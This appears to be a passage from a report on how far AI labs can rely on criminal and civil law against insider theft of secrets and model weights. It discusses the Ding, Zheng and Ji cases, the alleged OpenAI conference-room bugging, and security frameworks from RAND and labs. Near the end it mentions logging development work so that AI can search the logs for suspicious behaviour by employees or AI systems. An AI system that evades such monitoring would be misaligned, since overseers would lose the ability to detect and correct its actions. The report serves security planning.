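A foreign service can also make detection more likely, because payments and messages leave evidence that a lone thief would not create. The FBI can watch a known intelligence officer to see whom he contacts, or have an undercover agent pose as one. The state's help is therefore most useful to an employee when its officers are careful, and the employee has no good way to judge whether they are.

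### What the law can offer in return

Prosecutors can ask a judge for a shorter sentence if a defendant helps them. A recruited insider has more to offer than someone who acted alone, because he can identify his handler and describe how the intelligence service works. Those who cooperate early get the best deals. For example, the GE Aviation engineer whom the MSS officer Xu Yanjun cultivated let the FBI direct his correspondence, and prosecutors never charged him.

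An employee commits no crime by being approached, so he risks no prosecution if he reports it at once. Once he has supplied something, he has to confess to report it. Recruiters exploit this by starting with requests that seem harmless, such as the talk Xu arranged for the engineer to give in Nanjing. A severe penalty may deter someone from taking the first step, but it also lets the handler threaten anyone who has taken it. Promising leniency to people who come forward late would weaken that threat but also reduce deterrence somewhat.

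Even an innocent employee may hesitate to report an approach from a foreign state, for fear of losing access to sensitive projects or becoming a suspect. Military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives call that help one-sided, according to *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Charges other than economic espionage

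Section 1831 requires prosecutors to prove that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. If they can't prove one of these, they can look for a charge that doesn't require it.

| Charge | What prosecutors must mainly prove | Maximum prison term per count |
|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage (section 1831) | He took a trade secret, intending or knowing that a foreign government would benefit | 15 years |
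| Acting as an unregistered foreign agent (section 951) | He agreed to act in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control, and did so without notifying the attorney general | 10 years |
| Export control offences | He wilfully exported controlled technology without a required licence | 20 years |
| Wire fraud (section 1343) | He carried out a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, using electronic communications | 20 years |
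| Illegal interception (section 2511) | He intentionally used a device to record a private conversation, or tried to, without a participant's consent | 5 years |

Section 951 applies even if the agent steals nothing. An employee who only sends a foreign intelligence service a list of colleagues with money problems could be guilty. The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2019) used it in the Twitter case, where the stolen material was user data. But Section 951 requires proof of a foreign government's role. In *United States v. Rafiekian* (2021), a federal appeals court held that the defendant must have agreed to act under a foreign government's direction or control, and that pursuing the same goals is not enough. The section would not have saved the espionage case against Linwei Ding, since nobody showed that a government had directed him.

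Under export control law, prosecutors don't have to prove who would benefit, but they do have to show that the technology is on a control list or otherwise needs a licence. That is easier for a missile sensor than for an AI model. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule covering the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California can also count as an export, unless the colleague is a permanent resident.

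Wire fraud can cover stolen business information because the Supreme Court has treated a company's confidential information as its property. But prosecutors have to prove deception, and breaking a company's rules may not be enough.

The interception law is the simplest of these to apply to a hidden recorder, because the content of the conversation doesn't matter. But federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in, unless they do it to commit a crime or another legal wrong, so the charge works best against someone who was not in the meeting.

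### Zheng Xiaoqing and Ji Chaoqun

Xiaoqing Zheng was an engineer at General Electric in New York state who specialised in turbine seals. GE noticed encrypted files on his work computer and installed monitoring software. In July 2018 he hid about 40 files inside a photograph of a sunset and emailed it to himself. The FBI arrested him a few weeks later.

Prosecutors said that Zheng and a partner in China were using GE's designs in turbine businesses there, which had support from the Chinese government and worked with state institutions. He was therefore more like an entrepreneur with state backing than a spy with a handler. His businesses already had official support while he was taking files, whereas the evidence of government links in Ding's case came after the uploads. In March 2022 a jury convicted Zheng of conspiracy to commit economic espionage. He faced up to 15 years in prison, but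 the judge sentenced him to two and fined him $7,500.

Ji Chaoqun is a better example of a recruited insider, though he never stole a company's secrets. He came to Chicago from China in 2013 to study engineering, and Xu Yanjun was among the MSS officers who directed him. They asked him for background reports on eight people the service might recruit, some of whom worked for defence contractors. Ji bought the reports online and emailed them to China labelled as exam questions. In 2016 he joined the US Army Reserve and denied having had any contact with a foreign government. Two years later he told an undercover FBI agent that his military ID would get him close to aircraft carriers.

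In September 2022 a jury convicted Ji of acting as an unregistered agent of China, conspiring to do so and lying to the Army. It acquitted him of wire fraud, which shows that prosecutors can lose on alternative charges too. He received eight years in prison, four times Zheng's sentence, although section 951 has a lower maximum than section 1831. His attempt to infiltrate the military probably explains much of the difference. An employee could not have predicted either sentence from the maximum penalties.

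Ji returned to China in the November 2024 exchange after more than six years in custody. With full credit for good behaviour, he would have been released about eight months later anyway, so the exchange reduced his punishment only slightly. His case offers little reassurance to an employee who hopes that a government will bring him home.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the former OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room, has pleaded not guilty and is presumed innocent. He is a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who studied at MIT, worked at Meta for five years and became a US permanent resident in 2020. He joined OpenAI in July 2025 and worked on its product team.

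On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, and Alfozan was not authorized to enter it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). The device was a type of microcontroller that Amazon sells for $24. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it on or about September 28 and encrypted its contents, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The company recovered no files from the device's memory card.

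OpenAI says it used its own AI to work out who was responsible. The criminal complaint describes a chatbot account, linked to Alfozan's wife, that someone used to ask how to build a continuous audio recorder, listen remotely and encrypt the card. Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026) reports that some prompts concerned the custom header and MAC address (an identifying number for network hardware) of the device in the room. Those prompts tie the account to the recorder much more closely than general questions about audio would. Alfozan had also allegedly asked a workplace AI tool where executives and outside partners met.

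Cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed him near the room eight times in September, according to the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat. After finding the recorder, OpenAI put a camera inside the room, which allegedly filmed him looking behind the television on October 5. That day he also left a bag unattended in another room, and security staff found a similar recorder in it, along with his wallet and identity card.

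OpenAI dismissed Alfozan on October 9, the day the FBI arrested him, so he had no time to leave the country after losing his job. ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, which relays the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that he had a one-way booking to fly to Saudi Arabia with his wife and baby son on October 12. His lawyer said he had booked the trip before he learned of the investigation and was not fleeing. Either way, prosecutors would have had much more trouble bringing him to court after he left.

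### What has happened in court

Prosecutors have charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. They have not charged him with espionage or trade secret theft, and the first reports contained no allegation that a government had directed him.

Prosecutors have since described several links to Saudi officials. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that they cited frequent contact with an unnamed member of the royal family at a hearing on October 19, and that Judge Alex Tse refused bail because Alfozan might flee. According to ITHome, prosecutors also said that the Saudi government first paid for his wife's and son's tickets, and that a member of the Saudi military rebooked them after a cancellation. The defence replied that the man who rebooked the tickets was the brother-in-law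 of Alfozan's wife, and that she had left because of a visa problem.

On November 17 Judge Vince Chhabria, who also tried Ding, set the trial for January 20, 2027. He was worried that the defence was not receiving all the evidence it should (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Around the same time, prosecutors conceded that they knew of no evidence of spying, trade secret theft or work for a foreign government (The Times of Israel, *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*).

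A November 23 filing made the case look more serious. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that prosecutors found more than 160 hours of audio on his laptop, including at least one OpenAI meeting with a foreign government. They said he had recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September and photographed a confidential document about a deal with another company. Earlier filings alleged that he had asked for details of OpenAI's meetings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and had been in contact with the Saudi communications minister.

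Such contacts could be innocent. Alfozan was prominent among Saudi technology professionals in California, and the minister attended a round table he hosted. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer and say there is no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence.

Tse ordered Alfozan's release the next day on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Times of Israel. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one device and trade secret material on Alfozan's computer. Infobae's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026) reports that Alfozan must wear an electronic tag, observe a curfew and avoid contact with OpenAI employees. The defence plans to ask for a later trial date.

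As of late November, prosecutors had alleged that Alfozan had contact with Saudi officials, but not that they directed him. To add a charge under section 951, prosecutors would need evidence that he agreed to act under Saudi direction or control. For economic espionage, they would need to show what he intended or knew when he took a trade secret, and Chhabria's ruling on Ding suggests that the judge would look closely at the dates.

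### How much the lab detected

OpenAI found the recorder two days after its estimated installation, apparently during a routine check. But if prosecutors are right that the recording went on for three weeks, OpenAI did not detect most of it. The recordings were on a personal laptop, which investigators could search after the arrest, so the prosecution has already helped to establish what the company may have lost. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, but conversations among executives can be valuable too.

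Whoever planted the device left plenty of evidence. A trained agent would probably not research a bug from a family member's chatbot account or carry a spare beside his identity card. A lab that relied on the methods that worked here might therefore miss a more careful intruder, such as an employee trained by a foreign service.

The case shows very little about deterrence. Someone put a recorder in that room within a month of Ding's sentencing in the same city, so the publicity did not stop them. Nobody knows whether they had heard of Ding, thought they would be caught or had a government's promise of help. If Alfozan is convicted, other employees may become more cautious, but finding fewer recorders could also mean that people were hiding them better.

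## What can an AI lab rely on the law for against each threat?

A lab has to decide how much of its security can depend on fear of arrest or a lawsuit. That fear helps only if the person who decides to steal feels it. The table compares five threats on this basis.

| Threat | Who decides | Punishment the decision-maker can expect | What else the law supplies | What the lab's own controls must do |
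|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist employee | The employee | Dismissal, arrest and anything from months to a few years in prison, if the lab catches him before he leaves the country | Searches of his home and accounts | Notice unusual copying early and block bulk downloads |
| Employee leaving for a rival | The employee, sometimes with the rival's encouragement | A lawsuit, perhaps the loss of the new job, and occasionally prosecution | A court order within days to hand over devices and stop related work | Limit how much any one researcher knows |
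| Recruited insider | The foreign service that makes the offer and the employee who accepts it | Prison for the employee, partly offset by the state's help; almost nothing for the service | FBI surveillance, deals for cooperation, an arrest that ends the operation | Stop anyone from taking a valuable secret alone |
| Remote state hacker | His agency | Almost nothing for the agency; arrest for the hacker if he travels to the wrong country | Seizure of internet domains, public blame, grounds for sanctions | Nearly everything |
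| Foreign company that receives the secret | Its managers | A fine many years later, or sanctions, which hurt if it needs American suppliers, customers or investors | Damages, and import bans on physical products | Keep the secret from getting out |

### The reasons for each judgement

The law is most useful against the opportunist, because he expects to keep the profit, usually lives where the FBI can arrest him and has a career to lose. The FBI can also search places his employer can't. In Linwei Ding's case, it obtained warrants for his home and his cloud account, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Labs should also count contractors and business partners in this group. The National Law Review's legal commentary *The Huawei Verdict* notes that companies have usually let the thief in themselves, for example as a supplier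 or consultant.

A civil suit can deter someone leaving for a rival because it threatens the new job. But the lab needs evidence of copying, and a court can't make a researcher forget a training method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that former employees may not realise that something they know is proprietary. The law can't deter people from a theft they don't know they are committing, so the lab has to compartmentalise sensitive work to limit what each person learns.

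A lab can't know what a foreign state has promised or threatened, so it should plan as if the threat of prison won't deter a recruited insider. One of the stricter measures Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe is to let nobody open the most sensitive material alone. A foreign service would then probably have to recruit two people, either of whom might report the approach. For illustration, if each had an independent 20% chance of reporting it, there would be a 36% chance that at least one did.

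The lab has to rely almost entirely on its own defences against a remote state hacker, because indictments that never reach trial have had at best a modest and uncertain effect on the agencies that employ such people. Seizing a hacking platform's domains can interrupt an operation, but usually only after the operation has found victims.

The evidence on foreign companies is mixed. Huawei kept growing despite American restrictions, The Korea Times reports. The company says civil proceedings had already resolved the five trade secret disputes in the case, according to IBTimes UK's *Tech Giant Huawei Convicted of Conspiring to Steal Trade Secrets*. If so, the victims had obtained any remedy they would get from Huawei long before the verdict.

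After a jury awarded the start-up CNEX no damages for Huawei's theft, CNEX's lawyer told The Business Times that the company had no revenue or profits yet and had quickly got its product sample back. Quick recovery is the best result for the owner, but it can leave little harm for a court to punish.

The US International Trade Commission can also block imports made with stolen trade secrets, even if the theft happened abroad. It could keep out a copied chip but not a copied model that a foreign company offers online, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission's power covers physical goods and not digital transmissions.

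### Hours to copy, years to punish

A thief can copy a two-terabyte file of model weights in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. He can then run the model without the lab's restrictions or monitoring, and no court order can guarantee that every copy is deleted. By 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. RAND cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, a French AI company.

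The courts work much more slowly. Ding's case took more than four years from first upload to sentence, and even the unusually quick order xAI obtained against the engineer Xuechen Li took five days.

How much this delay matters depends on how quickly the secret loses value. Suppose a secret is worth V₀ when someone steals it and loses half its value every h months. If a court acts after t months, the value left to protect is

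V₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That rate describes the whole field rather than any particular secret, but it is a reasonable guess at h for an ordinary efficiency technique. The table also shows a secret that takes five years to lose half its value.

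| When the court acts | Value left if it halves every 8 months | Value left if it halves every 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 days | About 99% | Over 99% |
| After 3 months | 77% | 97% |
| After 51 months, as in Ding's case | 1% | 55% |

An injunction to protect a short-lived secret, such as a tuning trick or product launch plans, is useful only in the first weeks or months. Chip and data-centre designs can keep their value for years, so a later injunction may still be useful. A secret can lose its value when the field moves on or somebody else discovers it independently, and a lab can't predict either with much confidence.

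Model weights don't fit neatly into either group. Their commercial value falls when better models appear, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous. Neither damages nor a prison sentence can repair that harm or bring the weights back. A late punishment may still deter the next thief, who doesn't know how quickly his own case would proceed. But a lab whose main worry is misuse of a stolen model has to prevent the first theft.

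### Making punishment more certain

A lab can't change the sentencing guidelines, but it can improve the chance that it identifies a thief and that prosecutors can convict him.

An AI lab should start by making sure it can prove that it protected its secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury that Google and the prosecutors were trying to turn company rules into criminal law. "You can be a bad employee," she said. "That is not a crime." The best answer to this defence is a record of consistent protection. Confidentiality agreements should define what they cover, documents should carry labels, and the lab should give access only to people who need it. Labelling everything as secret would weaken the evidence, because the labels would no longer distinguish valuable training methods from routine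 documents. The National Law Review adds that a signed agreement lets the company sue for breach of contract, which can be easier to prove than theft of a trade secret.

Logs should show who opened or copied a file, when, and where the copy went. Labs also need to keep them for long enough. Google discovered Ding's main uploads about 19 months after the first one. If it had kept logs for only a year, it would have lost the first seven months of records, and the dates decided the espionage charges. Suspects, including system administrators, should not be able to alter the logs. For critical records, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest storage that nobody can overwrite. They also suggest giving each person's copy of a sensitive file a unique mark, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. Since 2017, federal evidence rules have let a qualified person certify many computer records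 in writing, which often means the lab doesn't have to send an engineer to court just to vouch for its logs.

Staff need to know that the lab keeps these records, because secret monitoring can't deter anyone. The lab can announce that it marks files and plants decoys without revealing which ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in 2024 that it planned to use fake model weights to detect intruders. Training makes it harder for an employee to claim he didn't know a file was confidential. It should also explain which conversations with outside safety organisations the lab allows, so that honest researchers don't have to guess.

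When someone resigns, the lab should promptly end his access, collect his devices and get written confirmation that he has kept nothing. Ding signed such a statement and it was false, so a signature alone is weak protection, but a false statement can help prove that the signer knew he should not have the files. The lab should also check what the person copied in his last months, because Li and the former Apple executive Tang Yew Tan allegedly copied files shortly before they left.

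The lab then has to call the FBI before the suspect learns too much. Google said it had "quickly referred the case to law enforcement", as quoted in SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024), but its investigator had already questioned Ding, which gave him time to book a flight. In OpenAI's hidden recorder case, the company gradually reduced the accused engineer's access, then suspended it and put him on leave, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). It also coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation.

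OpenAI's approach carries a risk, because a suspect who keeps some access can do more damage while investigators prepare. It works best if the lab can quietly cut off his access to the most valuable files. A lab should also have someone who understands the technology check the evidence before it accuses anyone, since the FBI arrested the physicist Xiaoxing Xi over blueprints that agents had misunderstood.

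### Why companies hesitate to call the FBI

In the 2014 *US State of Cybercrime Survey*, organisations said they had handled about three-quarters of insider incidents internally, without the police or legal action. As reasons, they cited weak evidence, minor damage or failure to identify the culprit more often than fear of publicity. The survey covered many kinds of incident, so it may be a poor guide to the theft of model weights, but it suggests that better logs would lead to more referrals to the police.

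Publicity is still a real concern for an AI lab, because news of a theft can alarm investors and customers and embarrass a company that has promised governments that its models are secure. Keeping quiet mainly benefits the company, by protecting its reputation, but it harms the whole industry. Employees learn that theft leads to a private dismissal at worst, and other labs might hire the thief without knowing what he did.

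A lab also gives up some control when it goes to the FBI. Whatever the victim wants, prosecutors decide what to charge and when, and they can drop the case, as they did with Pangang. They may want the lab to delay a civil suit to avoid warning the suspect, which conflicts with the need for a quick injunction. If the suspect looks likely to leave the country, the lab should usually let the FBI act first. If he has already joined a local competitor and the secret will be worthless in a year, a civil suit is more urgent.

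The last fear is that a trial will expose the secret. Section 1835 of the Economic Espionage Act requires judges to issue whatever orders are necessary to keep trade secrets confidential, as far as the rules of procedure and evidence allow. Prosecutors can appeal a disclosure order immediately. Since 2016, judges have also had to let the owner explain under seal, before they order disclosure, why the information should stay confidential. The owner doesn't lose trade secret protection by giving information to prosecutors or the court.

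These protective orders typically let defence lawyers and their experts see the material but forbid them to share it. The orders can't hide everything, because the defendant has a right to a public trial and to challenge the evidence against him. Prosecutors can reduce the exposure by choosing what to prove, as they did when they relied on only a fraction of Ding's documents. If they charge only attempt or conspiracy, they may not have to reveal the secret even to the defence. A federal appeals court reached that conclusion in *United States v. Hsu* (1998), a case about a process for making a cancer drug.

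Protective orders should work better for weights than for know-how. An expert can compare the digital fingerprints of two weight files, so jurors can decide whether the files match without reading billions of numbers. To prove that a training method is a trade secret, though, an expert has to explain what is new about it and why rivals would want it. A lab might reasonably not want that explanation given in a courtroom, even a partly closed one.

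### How security frameworks rank attackers

Most security planning for AI labs starts from attackers' capabilities. RAND divided attacks into five categories in its 2024 report on model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused those categories in 2026.

| Category | Typical attackers | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
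| 2 | Individual professional hackers | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, for their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Each category has a matching security level, so a lab at level 3 should be able to stop most attacks from the first three categories. Insiders have much less money and expertise than the figures for category 3 suggest, but they already have access. The framework groups them with criminal gangs because defending against either requires a similar investment.

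This ranking is useful for choosing defences but not for predicting whom the law will deter. An engineer in San Francisco and a criminal gang in a country that won't extradite its members fall into the same category, yet the threat of prison affects them very differently. An employee planted by a foreign intelligence service may look like an ordinary insider in the logs but have the backing of a category 4 organisation.

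Both reports concentrate on what labs can do for themselves, and RAND explicitly excluded government action from the first. The attacker ranking lists "legal cover" among states' resources, so it treats the law as a help to them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include confidentiality agreements from the lowest level upward, but to complement technical controls, not replace them. They add that the highest levels may require government help, for example with vetting staff.

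Later guidance uses similar categories. The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025) asks developers to specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside groups not working for a state. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses RAND's security levels to recommend stronger protection for models with more dangerous capabilities.

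Anthropic has been unusually open about which attackers it does not claim to stop. In May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, shortly before applying it to a model for the first time. The standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the change extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The narrower standard may have described Anthropic's defences realistically. But the law is also weak against insiders who have a state's help, so neither the standard nor the threat of prison offered much assurance against them.

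Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more ambitious. It recommends that developers of models that could automate AI research show that even malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, could not use those models to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends security roughly equal to RAND's level 4 for these models. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them if other developers do not. Its own plans include logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. Prosecutors could also use these logs as evidence.

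Anthropic also argues in the policy that if a credible safety regime bound rival developers, they would no longer have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. Such rules could then replace some security. Trade secret law already forbids developers to steal from each other, but it has not produced that trust. xAI and Apple both thought the danger serious enough to sue, although judges dismissed xAI's claims against OpenAI and have yet to decide Apple's. Labs could safely relax their defences only if a safety regime included inspections or some other way to detect cheating.
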